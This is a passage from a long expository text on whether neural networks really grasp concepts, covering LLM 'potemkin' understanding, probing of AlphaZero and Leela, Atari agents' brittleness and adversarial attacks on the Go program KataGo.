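The potemkin argument is partly a claim about people, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people on their tasks. They gave examples of mistakes that they believed a person who understood the concept would not make. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* describes earlier research in which people who could state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. Many who got it right still thought 798 was "less even" than 400.

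The psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan gave 433 short problems about everyday events to 46 language models and divided the same problems among 142 people. Each problem had a blank and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%.

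People's accuracy depended on details that should not matter. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. But people got 64% of such problems right for distant places and 58% for nearby objects. In a follow-up with more closely matched problems, 79% realised that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised the same about stew. The models tended to do worse on the same problems. Across problem types, the scores of one small model, gemma-4-12b, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy.

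Inattention does not explain the human errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions each person got wrong. A wrong answer the first time made another 3.84 times as likely, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the story, though. As with the grape juice that GPT-3 treated as poison, a reader may take the stove as a hint and assume that Ali is heating the stew. Coffee is less likely to suggest this. A person who answers "warmer" for this reason may still understand heat. Their answer would be sensitive to content, but it would not show that they lack the concept, and the same is true of a model that makes this mistake.

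Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the mechanism inside the models by examining attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. As a model read "The painting is north of Ali", they replaced a single head's activations with those it had produced for a sentence that differed in one word. The different word was either the relation ("south" for "north"), which alters the right answer, or the object ("mountain" for "painting"), which does not. Some heads affected the model's output mainly when the relation changed, and others mainly when the object did.

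They then switched off heads of each kind. Gemma-4-12b's answers quickly became less like people's without the heads most sensitive to content. Switching off the heads most sensitive to abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The combined results from 15 models showed the same pattern, and losing the content-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more.

So these models answered everyday questions largely by matching patterns, although they also contained abstract representations that affected their output. The experiment doesn't show how the best models avoid the errors that people make, because Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect their mechanisms. They suspect that better training helps such models form abstractions suited to the task, without making their representations more abstract in general.

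### Having a concept and performing well with it

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (the ability) from performance (its use on one occasion). A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and fail because of anxiety. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives both examples and argues that researchers studying language models almost always apply the distinction in one direction, questioning whether a good score shows competence more readily than whether a bad score shows a lack of it.

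The formal definition of potemkin understanding makes no allowance for someone who understands a concept but makes a mistake, as an anxious student might. It treats a system's interpretation of a concept, f, as the set of verdicts the system gives, so a single wrong verdict makes f differ from the correct interpretation, f*. By this definition, a person who once miscounts the syllables of a haiku does not understand haikus. The definition is more useful for showing the limits of tests, which is how Mancoridis and colleagues mainly use it. If a model passes the keystone and then fails elsewhere, passing the keystone did not guarantee understanding.

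In the rhyme example, GPT-4o's last answer suggests a failure of performance. The model could tell that "soft" does not rhyme with "out", but it did not use that information when it chose the word. A person filling the gap would probably try a few words and reject the bad ones. GPT-4o could not do this if it answered straight away. Models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves less often. OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 2% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

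Performance limits are a less convincing explanation for the other failures. DeepSeek-R1 could reason before answering, yet it was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at classification and worse at editing. Since a concept is something a system can use to recognise, infer and act, a model that recites a definition but regularly fails to apply it has at most part of the concept. But the results fit a complete lack of understanding about as badly as they fit full understanding, because a model with no grasp of these concepts would have misclassified about half of the examples, not 28%.

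### Newer models

Most of these figures come from old models. The cipher results are for GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024, and the potemkin rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Studdiford and Lupyan tested GPT-5.2, which is more recent but no longer among the strongest models at the end of 2026.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of the potemkin experiment. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for self-contradiction on 491 other concepts rather than repeating the 32-concept benchmark. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to answer its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is not clearly better than chance. It scored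 much higher at recognising its own examples of a concept (0.86) and its own non-examples (0.69).

On the same scale, the models in the 2025 experiment averaged 0.78 for examples and non-examples together, so GPT-5.2's scores show no obvious improvement. The comparison is loose because the concepts and prompts were different, which seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o's answers were the least consistent of any model's in 2025, but they were almost perfectly consistent on several of the 2026 tests.

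A model can also be consistent without being right. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the ten models' consistency with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, such as leaving out a safety warning. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This does not show that consistency causes mistakes, because the study covered only ten models and did not experimentally control their consistency. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests, which measured whether a model would approve an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent on that test without better understanding the concept.

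## AlphaZero: human chess concepts learned without human games

The language models in these tests were all trained on text in which people use and explain the concepts being tested. When such a model handles a concept well, it may only have picked up the way people talk about it. AlphaZero gives a cleaner test, at least in chess, because DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games or advice. Any human chess concepts inside it must have come from playing.

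### How AlphaZero learns

The system that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe has two parts, a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

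The search program, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to explore possible continuations one line at a time. At each position it favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely tried. At the end of the line the network evaluates the position, and this value counts towards the average for every move that led there. After many of these simulations, the program calculates the share of them that tried each move from the current position. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide than p because they take account of what happened further down each line.

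AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules decide the result, z, on the same scale as v. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages large weights.

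Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates the position's value at 0.2. The search runs 800 simulations and tries the moves 560, 160 and 80 times, so π is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. AlphaZero wins the game, so the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is 0.89, and its minimum would be 0.80, reached if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the search's and its value estimate toward the game's result. This improves the next search, which then gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

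The second term has the same form as the loss for next-token prediction. If every simulation in the search had started with the same move, the term would be −log p(that move). So AlphaZero's network, like a language model, learns by predicting, but it predicts the results of its own games and searches instead of text that people wrote.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Stockfish evaluated positions using rules its programmers had written by hand. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Much of its strength therefore had to come from how well its neural network selected moves to examine.

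### Probing for human concepts

To find out what that judgement consists of, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for concepts that chess players use. They took positions from 100,000 human games that AlphaZero had never seen. Each concept was a formula that a computer can apply to any position. Some came from Stockfish's evaluation, such as its scores for king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops.

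Material, the balance of pieces between the two sides, shows how a probe works. McGrath and colleagues calculated the material score, c, for each of 100,000 positions. They ran the same positions through the network and recorded its activations, z, at one of its 20 layers. Then they looked for weights w and a constant b that made

w · z + b

as close as possible to c. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the size of w forced the probe to rely on only a few of them. Finally, they tested the probe on 30,000 other positions and scored it by

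r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between c and its average)

If three positions have material scores of +3, 0 and −3 and the probe predicts +2, 0 and −2, the squared errors add up to 2. The squared differences between the actual scores and their average add up to 18, so r² is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0. McGrath and colleagues tested probes for every concept at every layer and at many stages of training.

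A high probe score means little without a comparison, because a chess position already contains everything needed to work out its material balance. The network can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. Both sets of probes did badly for many concepts, so the trained network must have made those concepts easier to read. As a third control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero.

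*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer version of the work, reports that a probe could read each side's piece count directly from the input. The difference between the two counts became readable only after the network was trained, and the probe read it more accurately in deeper layers. Because the probe could use only a few activations, it could not easily add up the pieces itself. The network had apparently computed the difference and represented it compactly.

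When McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts, material was again among the first to help, along with space (control of territory), after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility helped only after 8,000 steps, and became much more important from about 32,000, when many concepts also became much easier to read from the activations. When they predicted the value output from piece counts alone, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

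Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games played between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and the version at 32,000 had a solid grasp. He thought the main improvement after that was in king safety, particularly in judging which attacks would succeed.

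McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's overall score fairly well from AlphaZero's activations (r² above 0.75), but for a few concepts r² stayed close to zero throughout. These mostly concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop. The poor results may be due to a limitation of the probe, which could use only a few activations, whereas information about pawns can be spread over many squares.

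Some errors also reflected a difference in how the two programs evaluate positions. Among the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score were 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because another part of the program handles it, but AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account.

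### A readable concept may be unused

A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use in its decisions. It may also be detecting something else that usually accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety, for example, might be detecting how many enemy pieces are near the king. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only correlations. In one of their results, a probe could detect "imbalance" (Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces) in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last one, and imbalance contributed almost nothing to predicting the value output. The network may use imbalance as a step towards something else, or it may not use it at all.

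The obvious remedy is to intervene, but researchers can rarely change one chess concept on the board without changing another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal play.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this for look-ahead, a more demanding ability than recognising material. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, and removed its search program so that the network had to choose a move in a single pass. The network processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, so each activation belongs to a particular square.

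In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn has to take it. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting Black's reply. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information about h4, even though the rook doesn't move there until the third move. The choice would not depend on that information if the network merely recognised promising-looking knight moves.

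Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for instance by removing one piece, in which Leela chose a different move. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered position.

Replacing the activations on the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most sensitive other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%. This comparison excluded the first move's destination and the altered square, which matter for obvious reasons.

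Jenner and colleagues next found that one attention head often carried the information from the third move's destination to the first move's. They set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

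Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed, so the network could consider the move but not what the rook would do next. Such interventions reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried.

The researchers also trained a probe to identify the destination of the third move, given the destination of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a random network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela represents its own future moves and uses them.

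Jenner and colleagues, though, chose difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, which aren't typical chess positions. Most of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that didn't. The researchers also looked only at the best line, so they don't know whether the network compares several lines, as a full search does.

Leela's developers trained this version to predict the search results and outcomes from games that an earlier network had played, so it did not learn from its own games either. It learned to look ahead by imitating a search program, not people. This fits poorly with the popular view, which credits learning by acting.

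### Finding the right move and playing another

Looking ahead does not guarantee a good move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer in turn. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

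Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions and probes on these "forgotten" puzzles and found look-ahead working much as it did in the solved ones. The failure seemed to arise in the late layers, which tended to favour safer play. In a general collection of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract the tendency towards safer play, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

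That figure probably overstates how precisely they had found the fault. Most of the solutions were checks or captures, and a general push towards aggressive play would favour such moves whether or not the network had looked ahead. But in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose, so it had information that was not reflected in its choice. GPT-4o chose "soft" to rhyme with "out", although it could identify that they don't rhyme. In both cases, testing only the answer would underestimate what the system had represented.

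### Planning in Sokoban

Leela's network might look ahead only because it learned to imitate a search program. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no search program to imitate. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", which means it learns from rewards without a separate program that tries out moves in advance.

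Bush and colleagues used probes to find plans in the agent's activations and watched how the plans formed. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent began to benefit from extra computing time before moving at about the same point in training as the plans appeared, as one would expect if it used the time to plan. Its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. So rewards alone can produce planning without a search program to copy, at least in a small world with fixed rules.

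### Concepts that people may not have

Probes like those used by McGrath and colleagues can find only concepts that people have already named. In AlphaZero, most of the human concepts became no easier for probes to detect after about the tenth of 20 layers, which left much of the later computation unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched this later computation for concepts that people lack.

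They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that anything they found would be a late and probably sophisticated discovery. In each position, the search program had preferred one line of play and rejected others. Let z⁺ be the activations at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ those at the same point in a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector v with the smallest total size (adding up the absolute values of its entries) such that

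v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Such a vector represents something the preferred plan has more of or, if the inequality is reversed, something the plan avoids. It is only a candidate concept, because many such vectors fit just one position.

Two filters removed most of the candidates. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of candidates. They then tested whether each remaining concept was novel by trying to reconstruct its vector from AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. About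 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

One surviving concept involves provoking a weakness for later use. In one position, a grandmaster placed a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. If the pawn had stayed on its original square, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and Schut and colleagues claim novelty only for the way AlphaZero combines them. Their filter measures what is unusual in grandmasters' games, which doesn't establish that nobody has had the idea.

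Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
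|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of gains and losses must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but that conclusion would be much less certain than with the published error.

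The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues note that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The study could have separated these effects from concept learning by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then giving them the same final test.

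The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero did compare training on a concept's examples with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The concept's examples helped the early version more with new examples of that concept, which suggests that the vectors group positions that have something learnable in common. But they also helped it more with random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the examples being more useful for learning chess in general.

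## Breakout and Go: strong players that fail after a small change

The probes that found chess concepts in AlphaZero used positions from ordinary human games, so they provide little evidence of how well those concepts hold up in strange positions. Researchers have tested this more directly in other games. The longest-running dispute is about Breakout, an Atari video game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points.

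### Learning Breakout from the screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a DeepMind agent that learned seven Atari games, with a separate network for each. The network received the last four screen images, shrunk and converted to shades of grey. For each joystick action it produced a number, Q, which estimated the reward still to come if the agent took that action. The agent usually chose the action with the highest Q and sometimes a random one. Training moved each estimate towards a target:

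target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a on screen s, and s′ is the next screen. The maximum is over the actions available on s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the ball is still on its way up, so r is 0 for every action, and the highest estimate for any action on the next screen is 10. If γ is 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the network's estimate was 6, training raises it toward 9.9. Over ten million frames, these updates pass the value of a broken brick back to the paddle movements that led to it.

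The agent averaged 168 points at Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player who had practised for about two hours. A later version beat earlier learning programs on 43 of 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes a clever tactic this version found at Breakout. The agent dug a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back.

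According to a widely shared video, the agent "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that tunnelling works best. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, objected that the agent didn't understand what a tunnel or a wall is, and had only learned what to do in particular situations.

He could be right, given how the network is trained. Once the ball happens to get behind the wall, the network scores quickly. Its estimates rise for screens with a hole at the side, and then for the movements that open the hole. It can learn all this without grouping tunnels together as one kind of thing, though it may do so.

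### Moving the paddle

Marcus relied on an experiment by Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C, a successor to DeepMind's first agent, on standard Breakout, then tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game with the paddle a few pixels higher and 9.6 with an extra wall in the middle of the screen.

Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the size of its drop can't be measured from their results. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a fiftieth of what DeepMind's agent got in 2013, so it may not have been a strong player before the change.

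Kansky and colleagues' own program, the Schema Network, learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and uses them to plan. After training on a small version of Breakout, it scored 36 on the standard game, 41 with the raised paddle and 35 with the extra wall. So a system can learn enough from ordinary Breakout to play the altered versions. The Schema Network did have an advantage, because it received a list of objects while A3C had to interpret an image. But when Kansky and colleagues added similar information to A3C's input, A3C still averaged only 11 with the raised paddle and 8 with the extra wall.

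These results support Marcus's claim about the paddle more than his claim about the tunnel. If an agent's control of the paddle depends on the paddle's exact height, the agent will miss the ball when that height changes, so it can't dig a tunnel regardless of what it represents about walls. A better test of the tunnel claim would change only the bricks, for example by opening a hole in an unusual place to see whether the agent aims for it.

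### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measured agents' scores before and after altering values in the games' memory. Most of the changes should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The table shows typical scores for three training methods, including DQN, DeepMind's original method.

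| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

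The Pong result shows that the agents relied on a shortcut. In the normal game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the opponent. When the opponent stopped moving, DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing badly. Earlier researchers had used a method that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence an agent. It highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be tracking the ball. In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road. When the traffic was stopped, DQN typically failed to get the chicken across even once.

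Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for another 15 minutes. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, but even IMPALA, which coped best among the agents that play from the screen image, lost more than half its score in ten.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. People could keep learning while they played the altered game, but the agents' weights no longer changed. Some of the human improvement may therefore come from practice. Removing the enemies from a game also removes the points for hitting them, and agents that receive greyscale images may have trouble distinguishing a red ball from a black background.

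Poor vision can't explain all the failures. Blüml and colleagues tested other agents that were given the positions and types of objects directly. Changes of colour no longer hurt these agents, but most changes to how a game worked still did. The failures also varied between agents. Red bricks made little difference to DQN or PPO, and IMPALA handled the Pong and Freeway changes well. So agents that learned by acting picked up different shortcuts, and in some cases the tests found none.

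Each of these agents had trained on a single game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that DeepMind's Atari networks, when trained for one game, could not play another well. Agents that train across many worlds get much more varied experience.

### Living groups in Go

KataGo, an open-source Go program based on AlphaZero's design, plays far better than any human. It is harder to dismiss as narrow and fairly primitive than the Atari agents.

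In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even by moving first. Players usually make a group live by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties.

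Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. It could look up KataGo's network output for any position, but not the weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which found a different way to win.

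The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the attacker captures the entire ring.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker is still bad at Go. *Human games*, a web page of the project's game records, includes a game in which Tony Wang, a novice player on the research team, convincingly beats it.

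A person can also use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes as an amateur, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo's weakness is therefore not limited to a sequence of moves that only a computer could find. According to Scientific American, KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

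### Counting round a ring

David Wu proposed an explanation in a LessWrong discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network may therefore add them up along the group, passing a subtotal from each stone's location to the next.

This works for a row of three stones in the open. Each end stone touches three empty points and the middle stone touches two. The middle location receives 3 from the left and 3 from the right, adds its own 2, and gets the correct total of 8. But if a long row bends into a ring with only four liberties left, the subtotals never reach an end. They can go round again and include the same liberties two or three times, so the ring appears to have eight or twelve liberties and looks safe.

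To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Its training also seldom required this. David Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Self-play seldom produced them because neither copy of KataGo was trying to exploit them. The popular view overlooks this weakness of learning by acting.

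The best evidence for the explanation comes from editing positions. When David Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement consistently went away across many positions. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. A few groups of activations differed strongly in layer 26 but not in the layer before. Training on ring positions changed the same activations. Neither result shows that the network counts liberties the way Wu suggests, and he was only a little over 70% confident in the general idea.

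### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won hardly any games. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each version:

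| Version | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After each of the nine rounds of training, KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, so it wasn't simply forgetting what it had learned. But it remained vulnerable to new attackers. They all used rings, which differed in things like their size or the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and find the attacks about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

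The vision transformer lost even though its layers don't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, which counts against one part of David Wu's explanation. The other part, the shortage of examples, could still apply, because the vision transformer also learned from self-play. Its training would have included few large rings, and it could have learned a similar shortcut.

The repairs made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations. The newest KataGo they tested is from May 2024, so later versions may be more robust.

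### Does KataGo know what a living group is?

KataGo has at least most of the concept of a living group. It has to tell safe groups from doomed ones in almost every game, and it does so correctly in a huge variety of positions, including ones where one group surrounds another. This is hard to reconcile with the harshest reading, that KataGo lacks the concept entirely and only recognises familiar patterns.

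David Wu's reading, that KataGo has the concept but computes it with a flawed procedure, fits better because it explains why the errors occur with large rings and disappear when the ring is broken. Probe results can be misleading in a case like this. The true number of liberties and a count that goes wrong on rings would agree in over 99.9% of games, so testing a probe on ordinary games wouldn't show which one the network had learned.

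The third reading is that KataGo merely lacks experience with rings. This is compatible with a flawed procedure, because a lack of examples would explain why training never corrected it. The disagreement is about whether more examples would. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training, the attack might take too much computation to find, and the lower win rates at high search give some support to this. But KataGo could also become that hard to beat by learning a long list of rings, which seems closer to what happened in the nine rounds.

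In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Nobody concludes that these people have no concept of length, and KataGo's network may have a similar blind spot. But people can trust a ruler over their eyes. KataGo's closest equivalent to a ruler is its search, which should reveal the capture but often didn't, even with ten million simulations. A person who had lost a few rings this way would also start watching for them, whereas KataGo's weights don't change between games.

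That last difference makes the comparison unfair to KataGo in one respect, because nobody has trained an attacker on millions of games against a human champion who can't learn from losing. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagined doing this to a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The copy might well have exploitable weaknesses too.

Looking inside the network would give better evidence. Researchers could search for a liberty count in the activations around layer 26 and check whether it is too high for rings. If they then lowered it to the true number and KataGo saved the ring, that would be strong evidence that KataGo has the concept of liberties but miscounts them. If they found no such count, or changing it made no difference, David Wu's explanation would probably be wrong.

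Researchers could find out whether experience is enough by training KataGo on rings of some shapes and sizes and testing it on others, using newly trained attackers. If KataGo could defend rings unlike any it had trained on, its main problem was missing examples. If it needed separate training for every new shape, it would not have learned the rule that a beginner applies to all of them.

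## Othello, taxi routes and orbits: do sequence models learn the rules?

Researchers had to infer from KataGo's failures what rule the network might have learned. This is easier with a small network trained by next-token prediction on artificial data, because researchers who generate the data know the rules behind every sequence and can compare them with what they find in the network.

### Othello-GPT

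In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A move can change the colour of discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

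In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small relative of GPT-3, on lists of Othello moves. Its whole vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can put a disc, such as E3. Nothing in its input stated that there was a board, that E3 is next to E4, or that discs change colour. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

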